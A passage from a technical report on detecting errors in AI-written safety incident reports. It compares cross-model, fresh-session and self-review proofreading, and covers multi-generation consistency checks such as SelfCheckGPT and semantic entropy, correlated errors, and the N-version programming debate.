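| Arrangement | Reviewer | Original request? | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Cross-model | GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Cross-model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Fresh session | Opus 4.6 | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
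| Self-review | Opus 4.6 | In the conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Cross-model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Cross-model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Cross-model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Fresh session | Opus 4.6 | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second pass | Opus 4.6 | In the conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score (32.3%), but its lead over the fresh session without the request (28.6%) was not statistically significant. Thirty texts are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two.

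Only the second pass scored significantly lower than that fresh session. Its prompt may partly explain this. The model was told to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so if it followed the prompt, it would tend to leave out errors it had already found. But a self-review and a second pass combined still matched only 53 of the 150 errors in the first run, compared with 64 for two fresh-session reviews. A second look from the same model is therefore better done in a new session, which can also be cheaper because the model doesn't have to process the long writing conversation again.

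Whether a fresh session beats a single self-review is less clear. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) originally reported that it did, after a first run in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and self-review 25.7%. In the second run, self-review led by 28.6% to 25.0%, and a corrected version of the paper withdrew the claim. The newer paper reuses these Opus sessions, so the two papers do not confirm each other. The experiment may also understate a fresh session's advantage, because Opus planted the errors in separate sessions, whereas Khullar's team found the strongest bias when models rated what they had just written.

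Changing the model did not help when the new model was weak. With the original request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, less than Opus scored when reviewing its own work. Its flags were the most reliable in the experiment, but it found only a fifth of the errors.

The best reviewer also depended on the kind of text:

| F1 by type of text | Opus 4.6, fresh session, no request | GPT-5.4 with request | GPT-5.4 without request |
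|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% |

On tutorials, all six cross-model versions scored higher than all four versions with Opus. Song suggests that the writing model's knowledge of programming helps it review code, while documents benefit from review by a model with different expectations. Incident reports are more like tutorials than programs, which favours cross-model review for them. But presentation scripts are also prose, and GPT-5.4 did worse than Opus on them when it had the request. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance.

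### False alarms from another model's gaps

A reviewer from another developer can flag correct statements because it lacks knowledge that the writer has. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from cross-model reviews (9.4%) to this problem. In 136 of them, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because its training data did not cover it. The same could happen with a newly approved drug in a hospital report or a new alarm code in a plant report. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the categories by hand, so the share is a rough estimate.

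Reviewers' severity ratings are of limited help in sorting these flags. Cross-model reviewers rated 70.0% of their correct flags as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. For Opus, the figures were 54.5% and 28.2%. An operator who reads only the major and critical flags from another model would still see many false alarms. Some of these may be real errors, though, because the program counted every flag outside the 150 planted errors as false.

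### Two reviews instead of one

An operator can also pay for two reviews and combine their findings. In the first run, a fresh-session review by Opus matched 56 errors and a cross-model review by GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 of 150, or 56.7%. Two fresh-session reviews by Opus matched 64 combined, or 42.7%. The gain of 14 percentage points from using both models instead of Opus twice was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

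These results do not show that two different models are better than one model used twice. GPT-5.4 alone matched as many errors as the two Opus reviews together, so it may have been the better reviewer. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts where this was possible, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, which was not a significant difference.

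The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors, more than it would have if the reviews' misses had been independent. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of matched errors only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The size of the gain also depends on the run. The three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best one. Across all runs, the mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while the pairs of fresh sessions matched 30.0% to 42.7%.

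Song obtained similar results on news. The models reviewed analyses of 12 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined, with 43 known errors. Over three runs, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, and Opus in fresh sessions found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, but that figure combines six reviews, so the extra reviews alone could explain the gain. At most 15.5% of any reviewer's flags were correct.

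Song found no such support after recalculating the comparison with an older dataset of published results on answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2. Reviews by the answering model and Claude 3 Opus together found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the answering model, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other researchers need to confirm these results before anyone relies on them for safety-critical reports. Song worked alone and used software texts in Korean, and the model that wrote them also planted the errors. Nobody checked by hand whether the program had matched flags and errors correctly. It could credit a flag for pointing to the right line even if the explanation was wrong. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted their correct flags.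 GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it could access. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files, but it could still have read them.

### Other evidence for using a different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that shared weights matter. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. A checking model received a problem and an answer and decided whether the answer was correct. It did not see the conversation in which the answer was written, so that conversation cannot explain any leniency the model showed towards its own answers.

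The team measured the benefit of a check as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model answers 60% of problems correctly and 75% of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when the checker came from a different model family. Training models to reason made self-checking less useful but improved their checks of other families' answers.

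Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because a strong model that checks its own answers has little room for improvement when most of them are already right, whereas the average for other families includes weaker models. But the team also compared the solutions of 12 models and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Room for improvement can't easily explain that result, which makes it a better reason to choose a dissimilar checker.

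Lu and colleagues also found that checks helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Comparing a report with a log may be easier than recalling a fact, because the right value is in the log, but none of the nine problem sets tested this.

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, studied texts closer to reports. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write news articles about events with false details, such as a tennis final on the wrong date. The models then judged whether the articles were true. These are the numbers of wrong verdicts:

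| Checker | On 47 articles by GPT-4o | On 45 articles by GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 2 |
| GLM-4 | 8 | 10 |

Both writing models made more wrong judgements about their own articles, whether they judged whole articles or single claims. But using a different checker clearly improved the results only for GLM-4's articles. All three checkers did about equally badly on GPT-4o's articles, which may have been harder to check. The researchers had also asked for the false details, so the models were not checking mistakes they had made unprompted.

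People often attribute such results to "self-preference", a model's tendency to prefer its own text when it compares two answers. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured effect arises because a model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is better, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by chance.

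To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1% of being the better choice, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave the other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, although about half of the results remained statistically significant. They tested mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

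Self-preference is therefore a weak argument for cross-model review. A proofreading model also doesn't choose between two texts, so the bias could only make it flag too few problems in its own text. Switching to a different model may not fully remove the bias, because models from different developers can write in a similar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style as one possible cause of the bias.

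### Should the reviewer see the original instructions?

Seeing the original request could help a reviewer notice what is missing, but it could also lead the reviewer to accept the writer's assumptions. In Song's experiment, Opus in a fresh session scored 28.6% without the request and 23.8% with it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in Song's earlier analysis (p = 0.057). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2 percentage points higher without the request and Flash scored 3.0 points higher, but Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 if its failed sessions count as zero.

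Without the request, GPT-5.4's average score hardly changed, but it scored 7.4 points lower on programs and 10.4 points higher on presentation scripts. A program has to meet its requirements, so a reviewer may need to know them. These samples are too small to justify a general rule.

A reviewer that isn't given the instructions can still be given the source record. Song's texts had no source record, so the reviewers had to rely on general knowledge and the text itself, which limited what they could check. Song also used fresh sessions to check the draft of the earlier paper, which a model had helped to write. One session found 15 errors but missed the wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. A later session that focused on the references found them.

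For a safety-critical report, it seems sensible to give the reviewer the requirements for the content, such as which alarms the report must list, but not the writer's interpretation of the data. If the original prompt for the pump-trip report wrongly described the log times as local, a reviewer that received the prompt would probably accept all the wrong times. The reviewer should instead get the time zone from the control system's documentation. No experiment described here has tested this approach.

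## Comparing several generations of one report

One way to look for errors in a report is to have the model write it more than once and compare the versions. Paired generations are two versions written from the same source record with different random samples, temperatures or prompts.

The comparison relies on the model choosing words by probability. If the log shows the answer to a question, such as which pump tripped, nearly all the probability should fall on words that give the right answer, so every version should give it. The probability spreads over several answers when the model has little information, and the versions are then likely to differ, as the password advice did in Cisco's test.

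A difference between versions is a reason to look more closely, and software can find it without determining which version is right. Agreement proves much less, because a model can make the same mistake in every generation, and comparing the versions would not reveal it.

### The steps of a comparison

1. The writing model generates two or more versions, each in a new session so that nothing carries over from one to the next.
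2. A language model splits every version into claims and matches those about the same event, value or action.
3. It tests each match. Two claims may agree or contradict each other, or a claim may have no counterpart.
4. The software flags every contradiction and every claim without a counterpart.
5. The operator, or a model that has the source record, settles each flag from that record and corrects the draft.

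The usual test in step 3 is entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two sentences mean the same thing if each entails the other. This test can be too strict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave the date 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year, and the software counted this as a disagreement. The prompt for a safety report should state how much precision matters. A one-minute difference is trivial for a phone call, but it may change whether the report puts an alarm before or after a trip.

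A claim that appears in only one version was either made up in that version or left out of the other. Comparing versions can therefore reveal omissions, but only if at least one version mentions the missing fact. Two sound versions will also include different details, so some flagged differences will be harmless. Fixed headings and a list of required entries in the writing prompt should reduce the number of these harmless flags.

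### The pump-trip report in two versions

Suppose the model writes the report on the cooling pumps a second time:

> The outlet valve of cooling pump B partly closed at 01:39 local time, and the pump tripped on low flow at 01:42. Standby pump C started within a minute, at 01:43, and production continued. At 01:55, the bearing temperature of pump B read 61 °C, which is normal. A technician should inspect the valve before the pump restarts.

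The comparison finds three of the five errors in the first version:

| Error in the first version | Second version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary names pump A instead of B | Names pump B | Flagged, and the log has pump B |
| Invented phone call | No phone call | Flagged, and the log has no such entry |
| Omitted valve alarm | Reports the valve | Flagged, and the log has the alarm |
| All times an hour too early | The same wrong times | Not flagged |
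| False reading from a loose sensor | The same reading | Not flagged |

The comparison also flags that the two versions give different advice on restarting the pump, which is useful because it sends the operator back to the assessment. However, both versions use the same false temperature, and the operator cannot correct it from the log.

Finding the missing valve alarm took some luck. If the model leaves the alarm out of 70% of its versions, both versions in a pair omit it 49% of the time, and comparing them doesn't reveal the omission. A proofreading model with the log could find the same three errors, and also the wrong times if it converts UTC. But comparing versions can reveal errors that nobody anticipated or described in a prompt, as long as the versions differ.

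### An example with 1,000 claims

An invented example shows how many errors a comparison can catch. A report contains 1,000 claims. The model always gets 940 right and always gets 10 wrong in the same way. The other 50 are unstable, and the model gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.3 in each generation. If two generations both get an unstable claim wrong, they make the same error with a probability of 0.2.

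A single draft has 50 × 0.3 + 10 = 25 expected errors. When the model writes a second version, each unstable claim can turn out in four ways:

| The two versions of an unstable claim | Probability | Expected number out of 50 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.490 | 24.5 | No |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.420 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Both wrong in different ways | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072 | 3.6 | Yes |
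| Both wrong in the same way | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.9 | No |

The comparison produces 24.6 flags and misses 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 of the 25 errors in the first draft. It therefore catches 14.1 of them, a sensitivity of 56%. The other 10.5 flags mark claims that were correct in the first draft but wrong in the second.

Further versions hardly help. If each unstable claim has five equally likely wrong forms, which fits the probability of 0.2, the numbers develop like this:

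| Versions | Flags | Errors in the first draft left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.6 | 10.90 |
| 3 | 32.8 | 10.05 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 10.00 |

The third version removes less than one more error and adds eight flags. From then on, almost every new flag marks a claim that was correct in the first draft, and the 10 repeated errors remain.

The example also assumes that the software never flags claims that differ only in wording. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the claims on which the versions agree, it would raise about 20 more flags, and the share of flags that point to an error in the first draft would fall from 57% to about a third.

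### Why the source record has to decide

Flagging a difference between two versions doesn't correct the error. Suppose the operator picks one version at random for each of the 24.6 flags instead of checking the log. In 21 cases one version is right, and the operator picks the wrong one in 10.5 of them. In the other 3.6 cases both are wrong. Adding the 10.9 unflagged errors gives 25 errors, the same number as in a single draft.

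Choosing the version that sounds better improves on this only if better-written versions tend to be more accurate. In the pump-trip example, the first version might look more thorough because its timeline includes a call to the contractor that never took place.

A report that keeps everything from both versions contains more inventions than a single draft. An invented claim that appears in 30% of generations appears in at least one of two versions 51% of the time. Keeping only what the versions have in common lowers the figure to 9%, but a true fact that the model mentions in 70% of its versions would then survive only 49% of the time. In the pump-trip example, keeping everything leaves in the phone call, and keeping only the shared claims removes the valve alarm.

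A majority vote among three versions does better than choosing one at random, but the correct form still appears in at most one version for about 22% of the unstable claims (11 of 50). All 10 repeated errors also pass the vote, because they appear in all three versions.

### SelfCheckGPT

Researchers developed this kind of comparison for models that answer from memory. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. The model wrote each article once at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. The researchers tested five ways of comparing each sentence of the first version with the other 20.

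The most accurate way was to ask a language model whether a version supports the sentence. An answer of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With *N* versions, the score of a sentence is

S = (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_N) / N

where x_n is the result for version *n*. If 18 of the 20 versions don't support a sentence and two do, it scores 0.9 and is probably wrong.

Human annotators had labelled all 1,908 sentences and found inaccuracies in 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the labels by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold for a flag moves from strict to lenient. A random score reaches only the share of sentences that belong to the category it looks for. The researchers also repeated the test with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the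 20 versions:

| Each sentence compared with | Wrong sentences | Seriously wrong sentences in partly correct articles | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random score) | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| 20 other versions | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Opening paragraph of the real article | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The middle column is closest to a safety report, where most of the text is sound and a few claims are badly wrong. In that column, one paragraph of reliable text was clearly better than 20 further versions. An operator who has the source record should therefore always compare the draft with it. Generating more versions can supplement that check but is a poor replacement for it.

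The number of versions mattered little, as in the example with 1,000 claims. The average scores of whole articles correlated with the human ratings at 0.78 with 20 versions and at 0.76 with four.

Manakul and colleagues also tried a score that takes much less computation, based on the word in a sentence that appears least often across all versions. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) builds on this by counting how often each word occurs in the versions, adding one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero, and pooling the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. This seems risky for a safety report because the score ignores where a word appears. If every version mentions pump A somewhere, a summary that names pump A by mistake doesn't look unusual.

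### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measured the disagreement between answers as a single number to find "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

Their method samples ten answers to a question and sorts them into clusters with the same meaning, using entailment in both directions. "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up in one cluster. If p(c) is the probability of cluster *c*, the semantic entropy is

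SE = − Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

A cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. If the model's provider doesn't disclose these, the fraction of answers that fall in the cluster can be used instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. With these fractions and natural logarithms, the entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.61 if seven have one meaning and three have another, and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

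With two samples, this second form of the measure can take only two values. Either both answers fall into one cluster and the entropy is 0, or each forms its own cluster and it is

−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

With two generations, semantic entropy has only two possible values, one for "same" and one for "different", so it cannot be used to rank the flags by urgency. Three generations allow three values (0, 0.64 and 1.10) and four allow five, so an operator who wants a ranking needs more generations than one who only wants to find differences.

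Across 30 combinations of tasks and models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral), semantic entropy separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 would be guessing. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached 0.69, because it counts two phrasings of the same answer as different answers.

Longer texts need extra steps because two versions of a sentence can differ without either being doubtful. If a model rewrites one sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split each biography into claims and write six questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. For each question, they calculated the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. They tested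 this method on 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, about 21 people. It detected the errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The same procedure could turn a line of the pump-trip report into the question "What was the bearing temperature of pump B at 01:55?" But a report with 30 claims would need 180 questions and 540 answers. Farquhar and colleagues say that poorly targeted questions caused most of the method's errors. Their prompt for the answers also includes the text written so far, so a mistake early in a report could influence the new answers and make a later claim look more stable than it is.

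These experiments provide only limited evidence about safety reports. For their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that some datasets provide with the questions, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. A model that writes a report from a log has its source text, so it should make fewer arbitrary errors. These results do not show how many of the remaining errors comparing several generations would find.

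### Newer methods for long texts

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared the methods that have grown out of this work. All of them split a text into sentences or claims, score each one and then combine the scores into a verdict on the whole text. They differ mainly in how they score a claim:

| Method | How it scores a claim |
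|---|---|
| Claim against whole version | Tests whether each other version, taken as a whole, supports the claim |
| Matched claims | Splits every version and compares the claim with the most similar one in each |
| Questions | Turns the claim into a question and compares several new answers |
| Claim graph | Links every distinct claim to the versions that support it and measures how central the claim is in the network |

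The first method has the simplest formula. If *m* is the number of other versions and e(y_j, s) is the probability that version y_j entails claim *s*, then

confidence(s) = (1/m) × Σ_j e(y_j, s)

Bouchard and colleagues tested several models and datasets, including 400 new questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. The first method did at least as well as the more complicated ones, and scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. So for paired generations, the software can test each claim from the first version against the whole of the second, and may not have to match the claims one by one.

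The test then has to run in the other direction too, because the formula scores only claims in the text under review. A fact that appears only in the other version gets no score. Testing the first pump-trip report against the second would flag pump A and the phone call but miss the valve alarm.

Bouchard and colleagues also had software remove claims with low scores, which made the texts considerably more accurate. A missing detail does little harm in an encyclopaedia article, but in an incident report the same filter could delete the only correct statement about a valve because most versions left it out. Showing low-scoring claims to the operator is safer than removing them.

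As in the earlier studies, the models answered from memory, without a source text, so the methods may rank differently for reports written from a log.

### What to vary

The simplest way to get two versions of a report is to run the same prompt twice at the same temperature. The versions then differ only by chance, and a contradiction between them suggests that the model gave substantial probability to more than one answer at that point.

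Raising the temperature exposes more of these places. In the two-token example at the beginning of the report, two versions would name different pumps 21% of the time if both were generated at a temperature of 0.5, 39% at 1 and 47% at 2. But a higher temperature also adds errors to each version, and many of the additional flags mark errors that a draft generated at a lower temperature would not have contained.

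Manakul and colleagues avoided part of this problem by generating the draft under review at temperature 0 and only the comparison versions at temperature 1. This can reveal some errors that the model makes every time it writes the draft. Suppose the wrong pump has the higher score, so the model always writes it at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the model still writes the right pump 27% of the time, so at least one of five comparison versions will name the right pump 79% of the time. Additional versions help more here than in the example with 1,000 claims, where the model made each error either 30% of the time or always. The rates of real errors probably span the whole range between those two.

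Changing the prompt can expose errors caused by the instructions. If a prompt misstates the log's time zone, every version written from it will probably contain the wrong times, at any temperature. A second prompt with the right time zone would produce different times, and the software would flag the mismatch. Software can also give the model the log in another format, such as a table instead of plain lines, to test whether a claim depends on the layout.

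A new prompt has the disadvantage of changing many things at once, including which details the model selects, so more of the differences will be harmless. The new prompt may also be worse, as happened when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts first. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the random sample, but they suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method. A different model could also write the second version, though different models sometimes make the same mistakes. How to weigh the three kinds of variation for reports is still mostly a matter of judgement.

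A language model's output often varies between runs even at a temperature of 0, which should make it identical every time. In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025), Er, İlhan and Kuran asked GPT-4 to repair 20 faulty programs and collected three answers for each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. They measured how similar the texts were, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the average similarity was 0.91 for one program but only 0.40 for another. The answers differed more at higher temperatures.

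Low similarity between two repairs doesn't prove that they work differently, since the same program can be written in many ways. The variation probably comes from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers, which can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. The model then continues from different text. Operators therefore can't count on recreating a report by running the prompt again. The software should save every version it compares, along with the prompt and settings.

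### Errors that every version repeats

In the example with 1,000 claims, comparing generations misses the 10 repeated errors, so the method's usefulness depends on how common such errors are in practice. Two studies have measured this, both with short factual questions.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if a model answers a question 16 times, once at temperature 0 and 15 times at 0.5, and every answer is wrong and means the same thing. The researchers tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

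If this trend continues, comparing versions will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a better model halves the number of unstable claims in the 1,000-claim example from 50 to 25 but still makes the 10 repeated errors. A single draft then contains 17.5 errors instead of 25, but comparing two drafts exposes 40% of them instead of 56%.

Tan and colleagues also tested how well different methods separate wrong answers from correct ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions:

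| Method | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

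The result in the first row is almost inevitable. By definition, the samples agree on self-consistent errors, so the entropy for these errors is near zero. Correct answers vary a little, which can make them look less certain than the errors and push the AUROC below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because they show that methods that don't compare answers also do worse on self-consistent errors.

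The classifiers are the most accurate, but they need labelled training examples and access to a model's internal states, which users of a commercial chat model don't have. A second model probably helps because self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of repeated errors. It asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from three datasets and collected three answers to each question from each model. It counted a question as a hallucination if all three answers were wrong, and called the error a "Ghost" if at least two answers matched or "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito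 Noto plays, although he plays football.

Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations from LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but only 16% to 30% of those from Dream. Disagreement between the answers separated Flickering errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For Ghosts, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, about what chance would give.

Darshan and colleagues note that this gap is partly circular, because they used agreement between answers both to define the groups and to detect the errors. They therefore kept the groups but measured disagreement in two other ways, by the words in the full responses and by their meaning. Ghosts remained harder to detect for every model and dataset, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

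The share of Ghosts depends heavily on which answers count as matching. It fell to between 7% and 56% when the researchers required each answer to entail the other. The number of samples also matters. In a smaller test with LLaDA, using 18 answers instead of three moved about one in five hallucinations to a different group.

An operator also can't use these shares to estimate what proportion of a report's errors a comparison would miss. Darshan and colleagues left out every question that a model answered correctly at least once in three attempts, which excluded the errors that a comparison finds most easily. Their definition would classify about 94% of the hallucinations in the 1,000-claim example as Ghosts, although repeated errors make up only 40% of the errors in a single draft. Both studies also used fairly small open models that answered from memory. This report has no comparable count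 for the larger models in service in late 2026 or for reports written from a source record.

It is not clear why some errors repeat. Tan and colleagues suspect common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Darshan and colleagues tested whether Ghosts are more common for popular subjects, where a model might fall back on a familiar answer, and found no evidence that they are.

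Several generations of a safety report may also repeat an error because it is in the source record. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted false statements in 863 questions about technical standards for the internet. Across several generations, a reasoning model consistently rejected the false statements in 92 cases (10.7%) and consistently gave a wrong answer in 484 (56.1%). In the remaining third it did neither consistently, so it may have noticed the error in some answers.

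The model could have detected the false statements because they contradicted published standards that may have been in its training data. But the loose sensor's reading of 61 °C is a plausible bearing temperature and is consistent with the log, so the model has no basis for flagging it in any version of the report.

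## Why repeated checks miss the same errors

The loose sensor is an extreme case, but checks also tend to miss the same errors even when the evidence needed to find them is available. An operator who combines several checks therefore needs to know their joint miss rate, the share of errors that all of them miss.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a check misses 14% of errors. If a second such check is independent of the first, it also misses 14% of the errors that got past the first, so the two together miss 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%. Three independent checks miss about 0.3%. But errors get past the first check partly because they are hard to find, so a similar check will usually miss more than 14% of those that remain.

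In the 1980s, software engineers had a long dispute about whether they could multiply the failure probabilities of separately written programs as if the failures were independent. The dispute concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to test programs by comparing them and to treat any output on which two versions agreed as correct. But two versions can agree on the same wrong output, and so can two reports generated by a language model. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting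 with many versions of a program again, because language models have made them cheap to write.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and returned 241 true-or-false values for each input. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

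The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those. The programmers also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task were hardest.

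Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were small and inadequately tested, and that the students who wrote them had not followed a rigorous development process. In a later study at UCLA, his university, researchers found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before that study's programs were accepted.

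In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had not tested independence. They also argued that it was wrong to count identical faults, because many of their own programs had failed together through faults that seemed unrelated. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had examined 20 other programs, written with methods close to UCLA's, and had also found that failures were not independent (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

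Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a vote produces a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors. This is a fair distinction and matters for reports, because comparing two versions of a report does reveal an error if they are wrong in different ways. But it doesn't show that the programs in this experiment failed independently. A separate vote on each of the 241 values gave the same results, and two programs that both get a true-or-false value wrong necessarily agree.

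Knight and Leveson did find that N-version programming reduced failures. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of groups of three programs at 0.004%, a little under 20 times lower than that of a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how the aircraft industry dealt with this uncertainty. Airbus used separately written programs in several later aircraft, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 because they would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements.

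Joint failures are also very hard to measure in aircraft software, where a catastrophic failure is allowed at most about once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates. Errors in machine-written reports are much more common, so researchers can count how often several checks miss the same one.

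### Why some errors get past every check

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to methods of finding errors, which include the repeated checks discussed here.

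Let θ(x) be the probability that a check misses error *x*. Two checks of the same kind, such as two fresh-session reviews by one model with the same prompt, have the same θ(x) for each error. Their joint miss rate follows in three steps:

1. For a particular error *x*, the checks work separately, so both miss it with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
2. The joint miss rate is the mean of θ(x)² over all errors.
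3. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty differs between errors, is defined as the mean of θ(x)² minus the square of the mean of θ(x). Therefore

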